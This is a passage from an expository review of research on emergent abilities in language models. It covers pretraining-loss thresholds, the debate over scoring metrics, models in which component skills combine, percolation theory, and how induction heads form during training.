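*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct evidence against the metric explanation. It plots performance against pretraining loss, a model's average loss on its training text, instead of model size. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with equal loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

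On eight datasets, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a Chinese collection of exam questions (C-Eval), and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese. RACE, a reading test in much the same format as MMLU, was among the eight, so the format alone cannot account for the threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that the threshold comes from the difficulty of the tasks.

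They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Performance still got no better than guessing until the loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score did start to improve earlier, but it can improve without any gain in knowledge. On four-option questions whose answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a model that always puts its full confidence in A has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so a score can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just because a model has stopped being overconfident.

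Du and colleagues use this to reinterpret the LaMDA result. The four tasks in the 2023 paper had two, two, four and five options. If the paper's scores were averaged over the options, a model that spread its probability evenly would get 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. The averaging is a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues calculated their scores, though a plausible one. If it is right, the smooth curves mostly show small models becoming less confident in wrong answers. Havlík observes that the dispute then shifts from whether a metric is continuous to how a score compares with the right baseline.

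A similar problem affects the falling losses that Wei and colleagues noticed in models scoring near chance. A model may assign the correct option a higher probability because it has learned what sort of phrase fits the question, which makes the wrong options more likely too. Du and colleagues cite measurements by another group in which right and wrong options became more likely together for most of training and separated only near the end. So a smooth curve for the right answer does not show that the ability to tell it from the wrong ones grew smoothly.

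The threshold is limited as evidence. Performance climbs gradually after it, so the curve changes slope sharply there but does not jump. Du and colleagues applied continuous metrics only to the two exam collections, so exact-match scoring could still explain the flat start on GSM8K. The figure of 2.2 is specific to one body of text and one tokenizer. Du and colleagues also confirmed the link between loss and performance in two other model families, LLaMA and Pythia, but could not test the threshold there, partly because no Pythia model beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K.

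"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" calls an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition keeps the word "emergent" but no longer requires the change to be sharp, which is one of the two properties in dispute.

### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

An average can stay flat even when the results behind it change considerably. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and divided its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They used a variant of the Brier score that depends only on the probability of the right option relative to the others.

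As models scaled up, their performance on the hardest questions followed a U-shaped curve, getting worse and then improving. Their performance on the easiest questions improved, got worse, and then improved again. Below the threshold the two trends roughly cancelled, so the average stayed flat. The average rose sharply around the point where performance on the easiest questions began its second improvement, because performance on both groups was then improving. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern in six multiple-choice tasks.

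One of the hard questions asks how the second law of thermodynamics ends the sentence "heat doesn't flow from". The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Smaller models gave this option an average probability of 0.18 and gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would fit without the word "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation can do worse than one that guesses. Its low score then doesn't reflect the physics it has learned, which will help once it handles negation. This resembles a person stuck on a problem because they have framed it wrongly, although the models are different networks and none of them switched from one reading of the question to another.

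Some of the early divergence between the easy and hard questions may come from how Wu and Lo grouped them. They defined difficulty by the scores of the models below the threshold, so those models were bound to do well on the "easy" questions and badly on the "hard" ones. One of the easy questions asks what share of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935, which few people would find easy. If small models share a tendency, such as a tendency to pick the first option, sorting by their scores will separate the questions on which it helps from those on which it hurts.

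Wu and Lo's forecasting method is a harder test. It fits one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the threshold, then extends both curves and averages them. On MMLU it predicted the rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. But Wu and Lo had two advantages that a forecaster with only the small models would lack. They located the threshold by eye after seeing the larger models, and they chose the form of their curves to match patterns they already expected.

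The result supports both sides of the dispute about metrics. Models that appeared static were changing, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But average performance on MMLU and on BIG-bench arithmetic still rose sharply under the continuous metric, and the curve became smooth only for a set of questions in Persian.

### What survives a change of metric

The metric objection shows that a curve of right-or-wrong scores can stay flat and then climb even when the models do not change abruptly, and that a score of zero on a short test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. It does not show that every jump disappears under a fair continuous metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains some cases but not all, and that which jumps reflect internal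 change remains an open question.

Better metrics have not made abilities generally predictable, either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) lists 28 tasks on which performance did not follow a regular trend. Sudden breakthroughs were only one of five kinds of irregularity. On other tasks, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, or showed no trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and that careful metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

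*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes sudden shifts in several continuous measures, including vocabulary and word length, at the same point in training, and presents them as signs of a real reorganisation. Agreement between measures makes it less likely that one of them created the jump. However, the paper concerns changes during training, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues were writing about model size. Researchers who use continuous metrics can also miss variation between runs if they train only one model of each size. Repeated runs may fall into two clusters of outcomes, and the average would describe neither cluster.

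Steady improvement is equally weak evidence about what happens inside a network. A network could replace one method of addition with a better one while its accuracy per digit rose steadily, for example if the new method took over on one kind of sum after another. Psychologists would call this change restructuring, even though it happened without a jump in accuracy.

### Right-or-wrong scoring in people

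The same objection applies to some evidence of human insight, since psychologists also score most puzzles as solved or unsolved. Suppose a puzzle requires several ideas, and a person's chance of having each one grows steadily over a few minutes. The chance of having all of them would stay near zero for a while and then climb quickly. A psychologist would record a period of failure followed by a solution, even though the person never came to see the problem differently.

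Psychologists have partly answered this question by measuring what people know before they solve a problem. Warmth ratings are graded, but they record how close people feel to a solution, not how close they are. The anagram experiments by Smith and Kounios are a better parallel. Each interrupted guess is still either right or wrong, but many guesses together can reveal slight partial knowledge, just as a larger test revealed the weak arithmetic ability of small GPT-3 models. Smith and Kounios found little or no partial knowledge, so the scoring rule is probably not the reason anagram solutions look sudden. Other puzzles may differ, because people often start looking at the crucial elements of a problem some time before they solve it.

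The comparison is also limited because a person solves a particular puzzle only once, whereas a model's accuracy is a proportion over many questions and can rise slowly or quickly. The person's solution comes at a single moment even if the chance of success grew gradually, so its timing alone cannot show whether the person approached it gradually or all at once.

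## The view that jumps arise when gradually learned skills combine

Some tasks require several skills at once, and a learner who lacks one of them fails however good the others are. To multiply two-digit numbers on paper, a pupil must know the times tables, carry digits and add up columns. If each skill improves slowly, success on the whole task can stay near zero for a long time and then climb. On this view, the new ability is real, but it doesn't require any abrupt change inside the network.

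### The arithmetic of a conjunction

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, give a simple model of this. Suppose a task needs n skills, and at every training step a network has a probability p of acquiring each skill it still lacks. After t steps, the chance that it has a particular skill is 1 − (1 − p)^t. If the skills are independent and the network never forgets one, the chance that it has all of them is

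P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.01, the chance of having one skill is 63% after 100 steps, 87% after 200 and 95% after 300. The chance of having all ten skills is about 1%, 24% and 60% at those same points.

That looks like a sudden gain, but what the formula mostly produces is a delay:

| Skills needed | Steps until P reaches 10% | Steps until P reaches 90% | Steps in between |
|---|---|---|---|
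| 1 | 11 | 230 | 219 |
| 10 | 158 | 454 | 296 |
| 100 | 377 | 683 | 306 |

The climb from 10% to 90% takes slightly longer for ten or a hundred skills than for one, and it looks steep only in comparison with the wait before it. Reaching 90% takes about 21 times as much training as reaching 10% for a single skill, but less than twice as much for a hundred. Graphs of ability against scale usually have a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so an ability that requires many skills at once would appear to rise abruptly.

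The time needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of skills. Okawa and colleagues infer that as a network keeps acquiring basic skills, the range of tasks it can do with them should grow explosively, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of skills.

They tested the idea on a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing random noise step by step. Each training image showed a circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small, and came with a code for these three properties. Some combinations never appeared in training. The small blue triangle was the hardest of these because it differed from every training image in at least two properties.

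The network drew rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the data, but it drew nearly everything in red, the more common colour, until the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, it could draw blue in new combinations that differed from a training image by one property. Around the fortieth, it suddenly began to draw small blue triangles. A similar order appeared with photographs of faces, with one exception that the researchers attributed to the imbalance between men and women in the data.

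Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that three classifiers, for shape, colour and size, gave to the right answers. This score jumped, while an additive score rose smoothly. The separate scores show that colour lagged behind shape and size until late in training. Much of the jump therefore came from the model learning colour late, and multiplication does not explain why it learned colour late or how quickly it did so.

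### Multiplication in the task and in the score

The measurement objection rests on much the same arithmetic, since under exact-match scoring the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of getting each token right. But that multiplication comes from the scoring rule, so marking a ten-token answer token by token changes only the score. When each step of a task uses the result of the one before, the multiplication comes from the task itself. An early mistake then gives the later steps wrong input, and a different marking rule cannot correct the result.

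The small blue triangle falls between these cases. A small red triangle has two of its three properties, and whether that counts as progress depends on what the user wanted. For multi-step tasks, giving the model the piece it lacks is a better test than changing the score. If a model fails a problem but finishes it correctly once it has the right intermediate result, it already had the skills for the later steps.

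*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) traces a jump in language models to steps of this kind. In one question, someone says on Korean Foundation Day in 1993 that their birthday was the day before yesterday, and the model must give the lunar date three days after that birthday. It has to know that the holiday falls on 3 October, go back two days, add three and convert the result to the lunar calendar. Other questions ask for a person's zodiac animal and take up to seven steps.

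The researchers tested 20 models on 50 questions of each type. Models trained with less than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that. The best model, OpenAI's o1, averaged 45%. A second language model compared each answer with a worked solution and located the mistake.

Son and colleagues then left out the five best models, fitted a straight line to the accuracy of the others at each step, and used these lines to predict how the best ones would do. The predictions held at every step except the last. In the zodiac questions, that step is a simple division, which few people would call an emergent ability. Son and colleagues suggest that the jump comes from errors that accumulate across the steps.

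This explanation is plausible, but Son and colleagues' result fits it imperfectly. If a model gets each of seven steps right 90% of the time, 53% of its solutions are correct after six steps and 48% after seven. Accumulated errors should therefore bend the curve for the sixth step almost as much as the curve for the seventh, so the results should have started to depart from a straight line earlier. Son and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis and expect that splitting the tasks into smaller steps would reveal steady trends throughout. Giving the models correct results for the earlier steps would test the explanation more directly.

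### Parts that help or hinder one another

The formula for P treats the skills as independent, but the parts of a network learn together, and that can make a jump much sharper. Suppose that a network's output is the product of two weights, a and b, and that the right output is 1. With a loss of ½(1 − ab)², gradient descent changes a at the rate

b(1 − ab)

and changes b at the rate a(1 − ab). When both weights are small, neither gets much of a push, because improving one hardly matters while the other is useless. Each bit of growth in one then speeds up the other.

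If the weights start out equal, their product u changes at the rate 2u(1 − u), which gives an S-shaped curve. Starting from 0.0001, u takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 2.2 to reach 0.9. Starting from 0.000001, it takes 5.8 units to reach 0.1 and the same 2.2 after that. A smaller starting value therefore lengthens the plateau but doesn't slow the climb. More weights in the product would lengthen the plateau further.

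In this case the loss itself stays nearly flat and then falls rapidly, while each part grows slowly and then rapidly. Giving partial credit for a or b would not smooth out the curve, although partial credit does so for independent skills. Transformers contain many such products. Attention, which draws on earlier tokens, multiplies several weight matrices, and induction heads depend on two attention components that work in sequence.

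Subskills learned in parallel can also interfere with one another, either briefly or permanently, as *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes in transformers learning to compare or sort numbers. In an addition experiment, the researchers replaced the thousands digit of the answers with random digits. The networks then failed to learn any of the lower digits, even though these can be calculated without the thousands digit.

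### Combinations that never appeared in training

Language draws on thousands of skills, and a model's training text can't contain every combination of them. Ten thousand skills form about 400 trillion different sets of four. If a model can handle even a tenth of those sets, it must be handling many that its training text did not contain.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, try to explain this without modelling training. They use a graph that links each short text to the skills a reader needs to understand it. In one of their examples, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader has to understand pronouns and causes and know what councilmen worry about.

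The theory depends on three assumptions:

- Each text requires a fixed number of skills, k, drawn at random.
- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a text, and its errors on them track the part of its loss that lies above the floor in the scaling law.
- The scaling law holds, so a tenfold increase in both parameters and data roughly halves that part of the loss.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts and a model ten times larger makes mistakes on 5%. If the texts are joined in pairs, the larger model makes a mistake on at most 10% of the pairs, so it does at least as well on pairs as the smaller model did on single texts. Each text involves k random skills, so each pair involves 2k, which can be regrouped as k random pairs of skills. Any guarantee the theory gives for the smaller model's single skills therefore also holds for the larger model's pairs of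 skills. Another tenfold increase in size extends the guarantee to sets of four skills.

The progression from single skills to pairs to groups of four is steady. Arora and Goyal say that "slow emergence" is the more accurate term, because performance on most tasks improves gradually. Their theory is better at explaining how a model could master so many combinations than why it would master any of them suddenly. It also depends heavily on its assumption about scaling. A scaling law describes loss on new text, which already contains unfamiliar combinations of skills, so assuming that this loss will keep falling means assuming much of the generalisation the theory is supposed to explain.

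### A cluster that forms at a critical density

The threshold is sharper if a capability depends on pieces of knowledge being connected. Percolation theory, a branch of mathematics and physics, describes how links between points form large clusters. If links are added between random pairs in a huge set of points, every cluster stays tiny while the points average fewer than one link each. At an average of 1.5 links, the largest cluster contains 58% of the points, and at 2 links, 80%. Links added near the threshold are no different from earlier ones, but many of them join clusters that have already grown.

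*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a network that learns which properties go with which things. Suppose its training data includes the facts that a man walks, that a man is stoic and that a lawyer walks. These facts form a chain from "lawyer" through "walks" and "man" to "stoic", so the network could infer that a lawyer may be stoic. No chain leads from "lawyer" to "rings", which goes only with telephones. When there are few facts, most chains are short and the network cannot make most inferences. Past a critical density of facts, chains connect a large share of valid pairs.

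The researchers trained a small transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. Each entity appeared with only 15% of the properties of its class. They trained the network to produce sentences, unscramble sentences and build sentences from given words, using new examples at every step.

The network mastered the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy at matching subjects, verbs and objects jumped from almost zero to nearly perfect. The loss fell suddenly at the same point, and unscrambling improved shortly afterwards. Accuracy at matching entities with descriptions stayed slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, then began to climb after roughly 10,000 steps and reached 30 to 35%. Memorised pairs could account for at most 20% accuracy, so the network must have inferred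 pairs it had never seen.

The percolation model concerns this last change, which was less dramatic than the one at 1,000 steps. Accuracy changed slope and then rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. This agrees with the theory, in which the largest cluster grows from nothing without a jump, much as magnetisation does in cooling iron.

For E entities and K properties, the threshold lies at about √(E × K) links. If new pairs appear in training at a steady rate, the number of steps before the climb should grow with the square root of K, so four times as many properties should double that number. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties, the start of the climb shifted as predicted, while the network learned grammar and subject-verb matches at the same points in training as before.

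This account correctly predicts how the threshold moves, which few accounts of emergence can do. It does not predict the step at which the climb begins. A class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, and the formula puts its threshold at about 400, or 0.25%. The training sentences contained up to 15% of the pairs. Unscrambling also followed a different rule. The wait grew with K to the power of 1.5, so four times as many properties made it eight times as long. With twice as many entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this.

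In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) build a similar threshold into a theory of model scale. They treat two skills as linked if the skills occur together often enough in the training text. They assume that a model that can combine skill A with B and B with C can also combine A with C. Once the links are dense enough, most skills belong to one cluster, and the model can combine nearly any of them. Advanced skills require basic ones, so performance can level off and then jump again when skills at a higher level become linked.

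They grant that the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look abrupt, but they hold that the ability to combine skills itself undergoes a true transition. That conclusion depends on the assumption about A, B and C, which they do not test on a trained model.

### Combining as a skill of its own

Training experiments suggest that learning the component skills is sometimes not enough for a model to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes training models to solve chains of small problems, in which each problem needs the answer to the one before. The researchers first trained all the models on the separate kinds of problem, and trained some of them on chains of two as well. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on chains of three to five. The models that had seen chains of two improved substantially, while those that had seen only separate problems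 did not learn to chain them.

A defender of the conjunction view can count the ability to combine skills as another required skill. That is reasonable here because the experiment isolated that ability. But if researchers can add a skill whenever a model has all the known ones and still fails, no result could count against the view. To make the view testable, they need to list the required skills in advance.

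In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning a verb into its *-ing* form or putting a word into capitals, and 38 composite tasks that chain them together, such as turning *run* into *RUNNING*. They followed publicly available language models through their first trillion tokens of training and recorded when accuracy on each task passed a fixed threshold.

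In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both. These 22 exceptions could not occur if the composite task strictly required both component skills. Some may be measurement errors, since the checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart and the three cases where the composite task came before both parts all involved the same simple task, giving the first letter of a word. A model may also solve a composite task in a way the researchers did not anticipate.

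Liu and colleagues also predicted each composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks that the model represented similarly. The predictions were off by an average of about 11 percentage points of accuracy when they drew on both simple and composite tasks, and by 24 when they drew on simple tasks alone. The researchers see this as a sign of a bottleneck in composition itself. But multiplying success rates could have a similar effect. If a task requires two independent skills and the model has 80% accuracy on each, it will get the task right 64% of the time, so predictions based on simple tasks would tend to be too high even if combining the skills added no difficulty.

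### Whether the last piece makes an insight

Some accounts of discovery sound like parts coming together. The French mathematician Poincaré (1908) recalled a night when coffee kept him awake and ideas crowded in on him: "I felt them collide until pairs interlocked". By morning he had established that a certain class of functions exists, and he needed only a few hours to write out the results. The riddle whose answer is *horse* has a similar structure, since the answer must fit all three clues.

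In the four-tree puzzle, by contrast, the solver has to give up the wrong assumption that the ground is flat. In the formula for P, skills only accumulate, so no choice of n or p can represent a learner who succeeds by discarding something. The view may therefore describe the many sudden solutions that involve little restructuring better than it describes this puzzle.

Poincaré's night is mixed evidence for this view. According to the longer extract in Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré*, he first spent fifteen days trying to prove that no such functions could exist, and then concluded the opposite. He does not say whether he came to see the functions differently or found a way to construct some, and he was writing long after the event.

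Networks can also learn false links between features. In one of Okawa and colleagues' experiments, the only small shapes in the training images were triangles, and the network drew small triangles when the code specified small circles. Further training with a missing combination did not undo this false link between size and shape, and in some cases the network lost abilities it already had.

A single new fact sometimes reorganizes what a person already knows. In *Neural knowledge assembly in humans and neural networks*, Nelli, Braun and colleagues taught people the order of two separate sets of objects and then revealed how the sets were linked. Brain scans showed that the representations of the objects changed rapidly to reflect the new arrangement after very little exposure to the link.

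Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, studied a similar situation in simple networks that represent things as points and relations as steps between them. The networks learned two sets of points that shared the same kinds of step, but the training facts didn't fix where one set lay relative to the other. On 80 questions that compared points across the two sets, the networks averaged one correct answer or fewer. Rydel then added one fact linking the sets. After 30,000 more passes through the data, the networks averaged between 78 and 80 correct answers, while networks that continued training without the link still answered almost none correctly.

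The link also disrupted what the networks had already learned. In 468 of 600 runs, the network started getting at least one of the original facts wrong, though it recovered in all but one of these runs. The networks therefore did more than add new information, but the revision was mild because the second set mainly had to shift as a whole and could keep its internal arrangement.

The networks were also slow, typically taking between 2,250 and 24,000 passes, depending on their depth, to answer 72 of the questions, while people needed only brief exposure to the link. *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* describes a possible reason for the difference. Its networks, which had learned how to learn such orderings, brought earlier items back into working memory while they processed new ones, so they could update what they had learned about both. All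 of these experiments supplied the link as new information, though, whereas a person who solves the four-tree puzzle receives no new information.

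## The view that a network reorganises itself during training

A network can improve abruptly partway through training even though it still receives the same kind of data. One explanation is that it has switched to a different internal method for doing the task. Researchers can test this by comparing checkpoints from before and after the jump and looking for the new method. The best-understood case is the formation of induction heads.

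### How an induction head works

Each attention layer of a transformer contains several heads, which work in parallel and carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value the head passes on.

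Suppose that the input so far is A B C A. Since B followed A the first time, B is a good guess for the next token. A single head in a one-layer model cannot find it, because the key of B contains information about B but not about the token before it. Two heads in different layers can find it together:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of B now contains the information "B, preceded by A".
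2. The induction head in a later layer searches from the final A for a position whose record is "preceded by A". It finds B and raises the probability that B comes next.

Once B has appeared, the same two steps lead to C. The procedure works for any tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training, so it is more than a stored table of common word pairs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes that token more likely.

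### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, followed 34 language models through training. The smallest had one layer and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much easier prediction becomes later in a text:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

The score is an average over many texts, and a more negative score means the extra 450 tokens improve the model's predictions more. In models with more than one layer, this improvement was below 0.15 early in training. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and then stayed there. An improvement of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

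Induction heads formed during the same period. The model's overall loss, which normally falls more and more slowly, briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in the curve. The loss averages over so many predictions that learning arithmetic would barely affect it, so a visible bump suggests a widespread change. Because loss is a continuous measure, the bump also shows that right-or-wrong scoring did not create the jump. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never gained much in-context learning.

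On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models were much better after the window at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Copying from earlier text would produce this error, so the models had not simply become better at what they were already doing.

For the large models, the window covers only 1 to 2% of training, but it lasts as long as all the training before it. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints of each small model, enough to show the shape of the curve. They saved only 14 or 15 of each large model, mostly at doubling intervals, so about one falls inside the window, too few to show how steep the change was. They also trained each model only once, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. A second set of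 small models, trained only on books, went through the same change.

### Do induction heads cause the change?

Two things that appear together may have a common cause. For example, networks might learn at this point to pass information between layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the design of the network to make induction heads easier to build. In this "smeared key" design, each head can mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

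new key of token j = s × (key of token j) + (1 − s) × (key of token j − 1)

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The key of B can now contain information about the preceding A, so the model no longer needs a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the need to build a two-part circuit normally determines when the ability appears. It is weaker evidence that induction heads alone are responsible for the ability, since the altered keys could help any mechanism that uses the preceding token.

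The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models, a procedure known as ablation, and measured what the models lost. In small models with only attention layers, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. The results are harder to interpret in models that also have MLPs, layers that process each position separately, because in-context learning could come from attention layers and MLPs acting together. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on the large models. They graded their evidence as follows:

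| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, from ablations | Strong, from ablations | Medium, from correlations and the known mechanism |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, from ablations | Medium, from ablations | Medium, from correlations |

The last grade seems generous because the large models have few checkpoints and no ablations. They also have many more heads, which could form other circuits in the same window. Olsson and colleagues themselves consider this possibility the most compelling alternative.

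### What copying leaves unexplained

Olsson and colleagues' argument for large models relies partly on heads that do more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that met the definition of an induction head also helped with translation by attending to the word in an earlier sentence that matched the next word in meaning. Another helped with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right type. They suggest that such heads match and copy abstract features as well as exact tokens. This is plausible, but a few chosen heads cannot show how much of the model's in-context learning works this way.

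The score also has a serious limitation. After the window, it was about 0.4 for nearly every model with more than one layer, whether the model had two layers or 13 billion parameters. But larger models are far better at learning a task from a few examples, the ability that Wei and colleagues called emergent. According to Olsson and colleagues, large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text, which the score ignores. The formation of induction heads may therefore explain when a model acquires a basic form of in-context learning without explaining why larger models can solve more tasks with it.

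Some tasks require more than copying. If the input is "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:", the answer "Rome" is not in it. The model has to work out that the task is to name capitals and then recall Italy's capital from training. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) studies how networks learn to infer a task from examples, and describes several circuits that emerge in successive phases. In the first phase, the network ignores the examples and memorises pairs in its weights. If large language models learn in a similar way, the induction head is one of several circuits behind in-context learning.

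### Gradual parts behind a sudden change

To find out why the circuit forms so abruptly, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained two-layer, attention-only networks on a simple task (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, 2024). Each input shows two labelled handwritten characters, then repeats one of them without its label, which the network has to predict. The labels change at random from one input to the next, so the network has to look up the answer in the input.

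With five possible labels, random guessing is right 20% of the time. The network's accuracy first levelled off at 50%, when it had learned to choose one of the two labels in the input but not how to tell which was correct. Then accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99%, and induction heads formed at the same time. The network also did well on characters it had never seen.

The researchers then repeated the training with parts of the circuit fixed in finished form from the start, a method they call clamping. This let them see how the remaining parts develop when the fixed ones already work. They distinguished three parts: one records the previous token, one matches the current token to a record, and one copies the label to the output.

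| Part fixed from the start | How the loss fell while the rest formed |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Recording | Plateau, then a sharper drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Recording and copying | Nearly smooth decline |
| Recording and matching | Smooth decline |

The plateau and drop nearly disappeared when the network had only matching or only copying left to learn. A product of two weights produces an S-shaped curve, and Singh and colleagues explain the result by extending this to a product of three quantities. The sudden change therefore fits the view that gradually learned components combine. The reorganisation view adds that the combination is a new method, which researchers can find inside the network.

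Clamping also explained why the timing of the jump changed. The jump came later with more kinds of character, which slowed the learning of matching but not copying, and with more labels, which slowed copying but not matching. Most earlier work had concentrated on matching and treated copying as easy.

In the finished network, all eight heads in the second layer behaved to some extent like induction heads, and their contributions added up. The strongest head got about 98% of answers right by itself, and the other seven together did about as well. Networks trained with only one second-layer head each learned the task, but later than the full network. Removing one head from a trained network can therefore make that head look unimportant only because others do the same job.

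### What the training data must contain

A network can often memorise an answer in its weights instead of looking it up in its input. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) found that networks learned to use the input only if the training data had many classes and were "bursty", meaning that items of the same class tended to occur together in an input. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these effects in a network with two single-head attention layers followed by a small classifier that chooses the label.

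Having many classes slows memorisation, and burstiness gives the network more examples to copy from. Natural language has both properties, and it also has a few very common words and many rare ones. When trained on data with a similar distribution, Reddy's network memorised the common classes and still learned to look up the rare ones.

The two solutions compete, because learning one removes much of the training signal for the other. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) calculates that once a network has memorised the common answers, examples with those answers barely push it towards an induction head. Only rare items and items with unexpected partners still push it that way. Conversely, Reddy found that memorisation stopped once the network could look everything up.

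Several more papers examine how the data affect the timing:

- In long inputs with a fixed number of repeats, the push towards an induction head is proportional to burstiness, according to *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*.
- *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates how often a token recurs in a text from how reliably the same token follows it. Induction heads were weak or absent when the model could see only 32 tokens at a time, and the paper tentatively puts the minimum at 0.1 to 0.2 for frequency and 0.1 to 0.15 for reliability.
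- *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that longer inputs slow the formation of induction heads. This need not conflict with the 32-token result, because a longer input can contain more useful repeats but also gives the head more positions to search.

Training data can affect whether a network gains an ability suddenly or gradually. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, accuracy rose more smoothly and the phases became less distinct as the share of bursty inputs increased.

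### A plateau that leads to the solution

Reddy also explains what happens during the plateau. In his task there are L = 32 labels, of which N = 8 appear in a given input. A simplified formula for the loss is

loss = log(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′))

where z measures how strongly the network prefers the right label to the other labels in the input, and z′ how strongly it prefers it to labels that are not there. At the start, both are zero and the loss is log 32, or 3.47. Learning to rule out the absent labels makes z′ large and brings the loss down to log 8, or 2.08. The network then picks one of the eight labels in the input at random, much as Singh's network chose between two.

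To improve further, the network has to raise z, which depends on three multiplied or nested factors: how well the first layer records the previous item, how well the second layer matches it, and how strongly the classifier responds to the result. The classifier gets stronger while the network is still learning to rule out absent labels. Once it is strong, even a slight improvement in matching lowers the loss noticeably. That speeds up further improvement in both attention layers, and the loss falls sharply.

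Reddy tested this by putting every possible label in every input, which made the half-solution useless because there were no absent labels to rule out. Only two of six runs found the full solution, and the other four settled on a worse one. The half-solution had been helping the network towards the right method, whereas the first approach to the four-tree puzzle is an obstacle. Reddy notes that large language models may not need this slow phase, because common design choices can align the classifier with the labels from the start.

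### Grammar in a masked language model

Other structures besides induction heads also form abruptly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. In "builds ugly nests", "nests" is grammatically linked to both "builds" and "ugly". Trained BERT models have heads that specialise in such links. For example, one head attends from nouns to their adjectives, and another from verbs to their objects.

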